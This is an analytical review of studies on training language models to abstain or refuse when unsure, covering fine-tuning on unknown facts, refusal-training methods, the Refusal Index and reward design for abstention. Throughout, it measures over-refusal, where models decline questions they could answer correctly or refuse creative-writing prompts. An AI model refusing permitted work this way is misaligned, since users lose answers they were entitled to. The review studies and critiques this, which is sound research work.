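If a developer leaves the correct answers in place, a model may eventually memorize them instead of guessing blindly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied how memorizing them affects the facts a model had already learned. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions about 12 relations, such as where a place is or who founded an organization.

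They measured knowledge more thoroughly than Kang did. They put each question in ten prompts, each with different example questions, and recorded the model's top answer and 16 sampled answers for each prompt. They classed a question as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the dataset. If the top answer was right in all ten prompts, the question was "highly known", and if it was right in only some of them, "maybe known". For the other known questions, only sampled answers were ever right.

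The model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. At the point where accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference if training stopped there. After 50 passes, when the model had memorized everything, their effect was severe:

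| Training examples | Accuracy on all test questions, early and after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known questions, early and after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Only maybe known | 43.6%, 43.2% | 98.4%, 97.5% |
| Only unknown | 37.5%, 25.8% | 95.6%, 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5%, 41.8% | 98.0%, 95.5% |

A linear model summarizes the trend. Let K and U be the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and N the size of the training set. Test accuracy in percent is then approximately

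36.9 + 7.3 K/N − 8.3 U/N

so each tenth of the training set that consists of newly learned facts lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. On seven relations that were absent from training, the coefficients were smaller but had the same signs, at 3.2 and −3.0. Learning unknown locations can therefore make a model worse at answering who founded something.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learns a habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. Such a habit would explain errors on unfamiliar questions better than it would explain the drop from 95.6% to 55.8% on facts the model had recalled reliably. The new facts may also have interfered with the old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

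Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. With a training set that was half known and half unknown, the results were:

| Targets for unknown examples | Stage | Questions answered | Accuracy on answered questions | Right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Early | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0 |
| Correct answers | After 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8 |
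| "I don't know" | Early | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3 |
| "I don't know" | After 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4 |

The blind-guess explanation accounts for the stable accuracy, since a model that can fit thousands of examples with one phrase has little need to memorize their answers. But the model trained on relabelled examples still gave fewer right answers in total than the other model, even after 50 passes. At the early stage, it refused 41 questions in 100 and gave about seven fewer right answers, so the other model probably answered about one in six of the refused questions correctly. Gekhman and colleagues showed that the harm from new facts extends to relations outside the training data, but they tested relabelling only on the 12 relations used in training, so they did not show whether refusal extends to others too.

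### Fitting the answers to the model's knowledge

Chatbot training data consists mostly of longer responses, which may mix claims that are familiar to the model with claims that are not. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared ways to adjust such responses to a model's knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on about 3,500 prompts from OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers and other contributors.

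One method, FLAME, replaces the responses with ones from the pretrained model. Evidence Rewrite also does this, then removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. UNITcut keeps the original responses but removes claims that the model gives low probability. In Recall Rewrite, another language model turns each claim into five questions, and the pretrained model answers each question twice. A claim stays if at least two questions get a confirming answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.

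For example, one response stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined, so Recall Rewrite removed the claim even though it was true. For 302 prompts, too little of the response remained, so the rewriting model replaced it with a refusal.

Becker and colleagues tested the models on 500 people with Wikipedia pages (Bios) and 500 other subjects, about half of which have no such page (WildHalu). They split the responses into separate claims and checked them automatically. The percentages are shares of claims that proved correct, leaving out refusals:

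| Training responses | WildHalu | Bios | Correct claims, Bios | Refusals, Bios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNITcut | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

UNITcut's result on Bios is the clearest improvement. The model made almost as many correct claims as with the original responses, while wrong claims fell by about a third, from roughly 9,000 to 6,100. The model almost never refused, so training can make a model leave out doubtful details without teaching it a refusal phrase.

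Recall Rewrite was more accurate but much less informative, since it refused to write half of the biographies. On Bios, the paper's main score, FActScore, rose from 34% to 76%, but this overstates the improvement because FActScore counts a refusal as 100% correct. The 248 biographies that the Recall Rewrite model did write averaged about 52%. Some of this smaller gain could come from refusing the most obscure people, although Becker and colleagues found that the refusals almost always concerned subjects on which the ordinary model made things up.

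Their most informative experiment kept the training prompts and the number of refusals constant and changed the claims in the other responses. Every version had 302 refusals and 1,777 answers. The researchers varied how many of the factual claims in those answers the pretrained model could recall:

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals, WildHalu | Refusals, Bios | Correct claims, Bios |
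|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 4 | 39.1% |

Refusals on Bios fell from 214 to 13 once half of the claims in the training answers were unknown. The blind-guess explanation fits this well, because those answers taught the model to respond to unfamiliar subjects with a confident description. If the model had simply learned how often to use a refusal phrase, the three versions should have refused about equally often. The training answers also became shorter, from an average of 16.5 claims to 13.8 and then 12.6, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

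The number of refusals in training still matters. When the researchers used the usual filter for claims but only 100 refusals instead of 302, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252.

### Three kinds of unanswerable question

Becker and colleagues also used UnknownBench to test whether these refusals carry over to questions that nobody can answer. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge (2023)* introduced the benchmark and found that language models often failed to express uncertainty on it. Its three parts each mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones rest on false premises in FalseQA and ask about invented concepts in NEC, and both datasets also appeared in the R-Tuning tests. In the third part, RefuNQ, they are questions in which random nouns were replaced with names of things that don't exist.

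The table compares the precision and recall of refusals after training on the original responses and after Recall Rewrite. The last column is calculated from precision and recall, which is possible because Becker and colleagues used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Part | Training responses | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Original | 83.1% | 56.6% | 12% |
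| FalseQA | Recall Rewrite | 74.0% | 64.1% | 23% |
| NEC | Original | 79.0% | 43.9% | 12% |
| NEC | Recall Rewrite | 71.4% | 66.3% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | Original | 67.7% | 50.7% | 24% |
| RefuNQ | Recall Rewrite | 62.6% | 79.1% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite had the highest F1 of the methods on all three parts, between 68.7% and 69.9%. But a system that refused every question on a balanced test would have an F1 of 66.7%, only slightly lower. Overall accuracy, which counts refusing an unanswerable question or answering an answerable one as correct, is more useful here. It rose from 66.1% to 69.9% on NEC and from 63.3% to 65.9% on RefuNQ, but fell from 72.6% to 70.8% on FalseQA.

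Training on refusals thus helped somewhat with invented concepts, but not usefully with false premises. This fits Jung and Gonen's finding that models treat invented concepts much like rare real ones. A false premise, by contrast, can consist entirely of familiar words. The last column isn't a true over-refusal rate, because the benchmark doesn't record which questions the model can answer.

### Rewriting the examples that affect abstention

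Luo and colleagues chose training examples by their estimated effect on abstention rather than by what the model knew. They compiled 300 questions that called for abstention, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise, and wrote a suitable response to each. For each of 64,000 training examples, they computed an influence score, which estimates how much more probable these responses would become if that example received slightly more weight. They selected the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, which should strengthen abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should weaken it.

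Deleting examples or doubling their weight follows directly from this estimate, but neither had a reliable effect. Sometimes abstention even changed in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Other weights did no better. Replacing the responses with abstentions had a much larger effect, as these recall figures show:

| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring examples rewritten | Lowest-scoring examples rewritten |
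|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the selected examples raised recall by 7 to 21 points, while rewriting the same number of random examples raised it by less than 6. Many of the selected examples had questions that seemed unanswerable. As in Kang's experiment, the effect of a refusal depended on which question it followed. Memorizing one sentence can't explain the result, because the researchers used 80 different refusals.

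But the models did not become much better at deciding when to abstain. Precision fell in all eight cases, and accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points. For OLMo2-7B, the figures imply that rewriting the lowest-scoring examples raised the share of answerable questions the model declined from roughly 11% to 24%. The training seems mainly to have made the models abstain more often.

The gains were also largest on the two kinds of question among the 300. On questions that lacked a necessary detail, rewriting the selected examples had no consistent advantage over rewriting random ones. The 80 refusals were general enough to suit any question, so their wording doesn't explain the difference. The models apparently learned to abstain on certain kinds of question, but not on every kind that calls for it.

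### Unfamiliarity or the look of a question

Kang's random refusals and Becker's fixed number of refusals make it unlikely that these models learned only a refusal phrase and how often to use it. The models associated refusal with something about the questions, which could be that they didn't know the answers or that the questions looked difficult, for example because they contained an obscure name.

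Luo's team found that examples selected with OLMo2-1B generally worked better than random ones on the three other models too. This makes sense for questions with no answer, since no model can answer them. The finding also means a model can become more cautious even if the training data doesn't reflect what that particular model knows.

Missing knowledge is very unlikely to explain some of the refusals. On an instruction-following test, Becker's Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them for creative writing. It refused none of the school maths problems in another test, so the tendency to refuse did not spread to all tasks.

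Combining Kang's fixed number of refusals with Cheng and colleagues' labels from other models could show whether a model refuses questions because it lacks the knowledge or because they look difficult. If Llama 2 refused the same questions whichever model's errors supplied the labels, it would probably be responding to how difficult the questions look. If its refusals matched the gaps in its knowledge only after training on its own errors, that would be much better evidence that it had learned to base refusals on what it knows.

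## Refusing questions the model can answer

A model usually gives fewer right answers after refusal training, as happened when Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the Idk dataset. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) attribute this to two kinds of conflict in the training data. Their method, CRaFT, is meant to leave out the examples that cause these conflicts.

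### Opposite targets for similar questions

Suppose a model answers "the Danube" when asked which river flows through Vienna, and gives the same answer for Graz. The first answer is correct, but Graz is on the Mur, so the training target is "the Danube" for Vienna and "I don't know" for Graz. The model represents the two questions in nearly the same way but is trained to answer one and refuse the other, which Zhu and colleagues call a static conflict.

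A model that can't tell known questions from unknown ones has to split its probability between answering and refusing. Zhu's team trained on four unknown questions for every known one. If similar questions occurred in that ratio, the model would fit the data best by giving refusal a probability of 80%. A system that always outputs its most likely response would then refuse all of them, including a new question about Linz, which is on the Danube.

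To measure these conflicts, the researchers compared the model's internal vectors for the questions. They counted an unknown question as conflicting if its vector had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with that of some known question (identical directions score 1). Such pairs were common across several models and datasets. The river example suggests that they occur because the same internal state can produce an answer that is right for one question and wrong for another. This is simpler than the paper's explanation, which relies on sudden jumps in the softmax function even though softmax is continuous.

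CRaFT therefore also uses the model's certainty, which doesn't depend on the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, certainty is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled responses.

The second kind of conflict, which Zhu and colleagues call dynamic, comes from labels that go out of date as fine-tuning improves a model's answers. To find such labels, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then tested it again on the whole training set. Among the MMLU questions where Llama 3 8B had given the correct option a probability below 50%, that probability rose on 69% after fine-tuning.

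But any increase counts, even from 20% to 21%, so this doesn't mean that 69% of the unknown questions became answerable. On TriviaQA, only 12% to 23% improved, depending on how many questions the copy was trained on.

### What CRaFT gained

CRaFT discards unknown questions on which the copy did no worse than the original model. It then keeps the remaining unknown questions with the least certain answers and the known questions with the most certain answers. It would probably drop the Graz question, because the model is confidently wrong about it. This removes the conflict with Vienna, but gives the model little training in refusing the questions it gets wrong most confidently.

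Zhu and colleagues score a trained model by

score = c − w × (c₀ / w₀)

where c and w are its percentages of right and wrong answers, and c₀ and w₀ are those of the original model. Refusing at random reduces right and wrong answers by the same factor, so it scores zero. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on MMLU:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
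| Prompt that allows refusal | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 15.6 |
| Training labels based on correctness alone | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 20.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 34.0 |

CRaFT scored higher than training with labels based on correctness alone in all eight comparisons, across two Llama models and four datasets. Using both of its filters beat using either one alone in six of the eight. But in seven of the eight, CRaFT refused more questions and gave fewer right answers than correctness-only training, which is odd for a method meant to reduce over-refusal. On MMLU, its extra refusals removed 12.0 wrong answers and 10.6 right ones per 100 questions. That is better than refusing at random, which would remove about three right answers for every wrong one.

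### Choosing examples by their gradients

A successor method works with gradients, which determine how a training step on an example changes the model's weights. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, estimate how much a step on example a lowers the loss on example b as

influence = η g_a · g_b

where g_a and g_b are the gradients for the two examples and η is the size of the step. For each unknown question with "I don't know" as its target, they calculate its average influence on refusing other unknown questions and keep the examples with the highest values. They then weight each example by exp(s/τ), where s is its influence on refusing unknown questions minus its influence on refusing known ones. They set τ to 0.05, so an example with an s that is 0.05 higher gets 2.7 times the weight.

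On multiple-choice questions, GRAIT scored 2 to 13 points higher than CRaFT. For Llama 3 on MMLU, it reduced wrong answers to 6.9% but also reduced right answers to 50.4%. GRAIT's advantage on open questions is doubtful. In the GRAIT experiments, CRaFT was retrained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and it scored 14.8 for Llama 2 on TriviaQA, compared with 23.3 in the original study. CRaFT's published scores with full training are higher than GRAIT's in all four open-question comparisons.

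Neither model trained with GRAIT on TriviaQA did well on Natural Questions. Llama 2 scored about zero and Llama 3 scored −4.4, whereas the original models scored 5.6 and 5.0 when allowed to refuse. A negative score can mean that the model refused the wrong questions or that fine-tuning made its answers worse.

A smaller experiment by Zhu and colleagues changed which known questions went into the training data but kept the refusal examples the same. Llama 3 refused 43% of MMLU questions when the known questions were the ones it answered most reliably, 18% when they were chosen at random, and 11% when they were the ones it answered least reliably. Training on answers to borderline questions evidently makes a model more willing to answer.

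The GRAIT study also found a correlation of 0.886 between an example's influence on refusing unknown questions and its influence on refusing known ones. Because the examples that best teach a model to refuse questions it can't answer also tend to make it refuse questions it can, the researchers conclude that training can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it. The choice of examples also affects which kinds of question a model refuses. When Luo and colleagues rewrote randomly chosen responses as abstentions, the increase in abstention spread more broadly across question types than when they chose examples by influence.

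### Refusal training with retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. The search may find nothing useful, but the model should still be able to answer from memory. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested this with short factual questions. They first asked the model each question without documents and used its answers to classify the question as known or unknown. They then added ten documents, at most one of which contained the answer.

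They compared R-Tuning, which trains on prompts without documents, with in-context fine-tuning, which includes documents in the prompts. One version used only useless documents, and the target was the correct answer for known questions and a refusal for unknown ones. Another used only helpful documents, and the target was always the correct answer. A third combined the examples from the first version with others that mixed helpful and useless documents, for which the target was always the correct answer.

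The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The percentage of unknown questions refused and the percentage of right answers with a helpful document are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Training | Known questions refused, useless documents | Unknown questions refused, useless documents | All questions refused, one helpful document | Right answers, one helpful document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
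| None | 36% | 37% | 0% | 86% |
| R-Tuning | 68% | 76% | 7% | 79% |
| In context, useless documents | 27% | 58% | 23% | 64% |
| In context, helpful documents | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| In context, combined | 2% | 10% | 0% | 83% |

Without documents, the untrained model refused none of the known questions. When given ten useless documents, it refused over a third of the known questions and was hardly more likely to refuse unknown ones. R-Tuning roughly doubled both refusal rates with these documents, without making the model much more selective. The trained model was more selective without documents, the setting that matched its training, where it refused about 28% of unknown questions and 11% of known ones.

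In-context fine-tuning on useless documents improved the model's choice of which questions to refuse. But the model apparently also learned to disregard documents, since it refused 23% of the questions for which one document contained the answer. The paper's overall accuracy doesn't fully reflect this problem, because it still counts a refusal as correct if the model didn't know the answer without documents.

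The model trained only on helpful documents never refused in words, but its uncertainty still helped identify which answers to reject. When Zhou and colleagues rejected answers above an uncertainty threshold, the share of questions it either answered correctly or properly refused rose from 40% to 68% with useless documents. However, it also refused 24% of the known questions. They then also measured the model's uncertainty without documents, so that the system could rely on its memory when the search failed. Refusals of known questions fell to 11%, and the combined share rose slightly, to 70%.

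### Measuring which questions a model refuses

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Refusal Index, which measures how well a model chooses which questions to refuse, regardless of how many it refuses. The index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing each question and its probability of getting that question wrong. A model scores 1 if its probability of refusing always rises with its probability of error, and 0 if it refuses at random.

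A single response doesn't reveal either probability, so the researchers estimate the correlation from two passes through the questions. The model may refuse questions in the first pass but must answer those questions in the second. The researchers then count the questions in four groups: refused and wrong, refused and right, answered and wrong, and answered and right.

They then assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the refusal score exceeds one threshold and is wrong when the error score exceeds another. The overall refusal and error rates determine the two thresholds, and the researchers choose the ρ that best fits the four counts. They convert it to a rank correlation with

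Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

Consider three systems built on a model that, if forced to answer 1,000 questions, would get 500 right and 500 wrong. The first two use the same signal of uncertainty with different thresholds, and the third refuses at random:

| System | Refused, would be wrong | Refused, would be right | Refusal rate | Over-refusal | Accuracy on answered questions | Refusal Index |
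|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good signal, moderate threshold | 400 | 100 | 50% | 20% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Good signal, cautious threshold | 483 | 267 | 75% | 53% | 93% | 0.80 |
| Random refusals | 250 | 250 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

For the first system, the refusal and error rates are both 50%, so the share of questions that are both refused and wrong is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Setting this share to 0.4 gives a ρ of 0.81 and an index of 0.80.

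The first and third systems have the same refusal rate, but only the first refuses mainly the questions it would get wrong. The cautious and random systems have similar over-refusal rates for different reasons. A developer could lower the cautious system's rate to 20% by moving its threshold, but any change to the random system that restores right answers also restores an equal number of wrong ones.

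### How models rank

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA. These are some of the highest and lowest scores, with two from the middle of the range:

| Model | Refusal rate | Right answers, all questions | Accuracy on answered questions | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 2% | 37% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74% | 5% | 20% | 0.49 |
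| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 16% | 32% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 36% | 0.28 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 71% | 5% | 17% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 8% | 14% | 0.12 |

Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.5-Air score almost the same on the first three measures, but their indices are far apart because they refused different questions. The figures imply that GLM-4.5-Air would have answered about 11% of its refused questions correctly if forced to answer, compared with about 4% for Qwen. GPT-4.1 gave the most correct answers of any model in the table but had one of the lower indices. Across all the models, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index.

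The differences between the top three models are too small to rank them, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Gemma-3-12B's published interval doesn't contain its estimate of 0.25, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

The researchers also gave five models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. The index varied much less than the refusal rate, with an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.09 compared with 0.39. The prompts seem mainly to change the threshold for refusing. Gemma was again an exception, with a coefficient of 0.23 for the index.

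The index was lower when tests included unhelpful documents. Across five models, it averaged 0.48 on questions about Wikipedia facts asked without documents, 0.24 when the test included questions with contradictory documents, and 0.32 when it included questions whose documents lacked the answer. This fits Zhou's finding that useless documents make refusals less selective.

### A bad signal or a bad threshold

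A model that refuses based on a memorized cue, such as a rare-looking name, will refuse some questions it could answer. So will a model that accurately estimates its chance of being right but answers only when that chance is above 95%. A high over-refusal rate alone therefore does not show that refusal training taught only a superficial habit.

An experimenter can distinguish a badly set threshold from a signal that transfers badly by forcing the model to answer the questions it refused and computing the Refusal Index on both familiar and new kinds of question. If over-refusal rises on the new questions but the index doesn't fall, the problem is the threshold. If the index falls, the signal has transferred badly. An index that stays high shows that the signal works on the new questions, but it doesn't show where the signal comes from, since rare names may predict errors there too.

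The ParaRel results for R-Tuning's refusing version suggest that both problems can occur together. LLaMA-13B's over-refusal rate was 17% in familiar domains and 40% in unseen ones. If the original model's answers are used in place of forced answers, the index falls from about 0.86 in familiar domains to about 0.67 in unseen ones. The model refused 70% of the unseen questions. If the index had not changed, that refusal rate would have produced an over-refusal rate of about 28%, so roughly half of the increase came from refusing more often and half from a weaker signal.

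The published figures for CRaFT aren't enough for the same comparison, because Zhu and colleagues didn't force their trained models to answer the questions they refused. If Llama 3 could still get 66.8% of MMLU questions right after training, its index would be about 0.7 both with CRaFT and with labels based on correctness alone, and CRaFT's higher score would come almost entirely from refusing more. But ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 69.5%. If refusal training did the same, the index would be about 0.6 with CRaFT and 0.5 with correctness labels alone, which would mean CRaFT did improve the signal.

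## Rewarding abstention with reinforcement learning

Supervised refusal training needs a target response for every question, so developers must decide in advance which questions get a refusal. Reinforcement learning replaces the targets with scores. The model writes several responses to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. If "I don't know" has a suitable score, the model can learn by trial and error which questions to refuse. Scores based on the model's current answers also stay up to date during training, unlike R-Tuning's labels.

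### When answering pays

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero, the reward for abstaining, when

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 0 when c = 0, as in the grading that Kalai and colleagues blame for hallucinations. It rises to 50% when c = 1 and 75% when c = 3. A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 points from answering when c = 0, 0.2 when c = 1, and −0.6 when c = 3, so it should abstain only when c = 3.

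Developers can also give abstention a nonzero reward r, which changes the threshold to (r + c) / (1 + c). With c = 1, raising r from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 50% to 75%. In theory, developers can make a model as cautious as an application requires by choosing r and c.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Developers have often used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, rewarding correct answers to maths and coding problems but not abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues studied how reasoning training affects abstention using AbstentionBench, which covers six situations that call for abstention. Some of its questions are maths and science problems that they made unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

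Researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. They were worse even in maths and science, where reasoning training had improved their answers. Letting s1.1 reason for longer helped it solve more problems, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another.

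Both reasoning models had learned by imitating other models' worked solutions, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. The checkpoints of Tülu 3 are more direct evidence. Its abstention recall fell after the last training stage, which used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. In AbstentionBench's tests, a prompt describing when to abstain improved recall with little loss of precision, so some of the failure comes from how the models respond by default. The tests covered only models from 2024 and early 2025.

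### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP dataset before training and 8% afterwards. The researchers call this loss of refusals the hallucination tax.

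To teach models to say they do not know, researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact, making a condition vague or removing the question. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The edited version leaves out that the numbers start from 1. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training that included unanswerable problems, it recognized that many sets of numbers would fit and answered "I don't know".

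Two of the researchers checked a sample of the edits and judged 87% of them successful, so about one in eight of the supposedly unanswerable problems may have been faulty.

The model earned 1 point for a right answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise. Let u be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, given the signs the model can detect, and let a be the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Abstaining then earns u on average, and answering earns (1 − u)a. If u is 10%, abstaining earns more when a is below about 11%. A model trained with this reward therefore learns to recognize unanswerable problems, but also to abstain on problems it almost never solves.

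The table shows refusal rates after ordinary training and after training in which unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the data:

| Model | UMWP word problems | Edited competition problems | SelfAware factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
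| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

The smallest model hardly learned to refuse maths problems with a 10% share, but did with 30%. Accuracy fell by at most 5 points on school maths problems and by 3 to 10 points on a 2023 competition. With a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

Without refusal rates on ordinary factual questions, the SelfAware results can't show how selective the models were outside maths. The unanswerable training examples were all maths problems, yet the training appeared to transfer to SelfAware questions such as where all the aliens are. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge instead of surface cues. But they tested only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and all their answerable tests were in maths. A model that had learned to refuse anything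 other than a well-posed maths problem would have got much the same scores.

### Rewarding an explanation

A refusal is more useful if it explains what is missing. In one unanswerable problem, the model must find the value of x² + y, but only x is defined, so a good response would point out that y is undefined. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to give this kind of explanation.

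They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples of reasoning and responses that DeepSeek-V3 had written for questions from AbstentionBench. They then used reinforcement learning on maths problems from Shi and colleagues' dataset, about 30% of them unanswerable. The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Besides a point for the correct format, the rewards were:

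| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know" with a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

A small verifier model judged whether the explanation matched a reference.

On an answerable question, abstaining scores lower than a wrong answer, so the reward discourages the model from admitting that it can't solve a problem. In the notation above, abstaining with a correct explanation earns u − (1 − u) on average. This exceeds the reward for answering only if

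u > (1 + a) / (2 + a)

Even if the model has no chance of solving a problem, it should abstain only when the problem is more likely than not to be unanswerable. Abstain-R1 is therefore mainly a method for detecting faulty questions rather than gaps in a model's knowledge.

The researchers tested it on about 2,900 questions, most of them from the same AbstentionBench datasets as the first stage of training:

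| Version of the 3B model | Answerable, right | Answerable, refused | Unanswerable, refused | Unanswerable, explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Supervised, first stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Supervised, including the reinforcement learning problems | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
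| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Abstain-R1 without unanswerable examples | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Five examples in the prompt produced most of the increase in refusals without any training. Abstain-R1 refused fewer unanswerable questions than a model fine-tuned with supervision on all the data, but also fewer answerable ones. The gap between the two refusal rates was 48 points for Abstain-R1 and 54 for the supervised model, so reinforcement learning did not improve the choice of what to refuse. But of the answerable questions each model attempted, Abstain-R1 answered 72% correctly and the supervised model 62%.

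Liang and colleagues' method raised accuracy on answerable questions from 48.8% to 57.2%, and they conclude from this that it preserves performance on those questions. But the version trained without unanswerable examples reached 67.5%, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about ten points relative to that version.

The penalty for refusing answerable questions mainly changed how often the model refused. When the researchers removed the penalty, the model refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions and 36.2% of answerable ones. The gap between the two rates, 46 points, was almost the same as with the penalty.

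Gains were smaller on the two benchmarks that supplied no training data. On the multiple-choice questions of Abstain-QA, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while refusals of answerable ones rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. This is modest evidence of transfer, because a general tendency to refuse would probably have raised both rates more evenly. On SelfAware's unanswerable questions, refusals rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but the original model already refused most of them, and the test again had no answerable questions.

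### Answer rates that hardly change

TruthRL, a method by Wei and colleagues, penalizes wrong answers to answerable questions, which neither Shi's nor Liang's reward does. It gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It doesn't need labels for which questions to refuse, and because the reward depends on whether the model's answer is right, it addresses unknown questions as well as unanswerable ones.

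Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested whether changing the reward for abstaining makes such a model more or less cautious. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters separately on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure facts. They used abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. These are some of the resulting answer rates:

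| Model and dataset | 25% threshold | 50% threshold | 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 51.7% | 50.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 73.9% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 79.1% | 78.1% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 38.2% | 43.4% | 45.5% |

In eight of the nine combinations, the answer rate varied by less than five points. The exception was Llama on PopQA, which answered more questions as the reward for abstaining rose.

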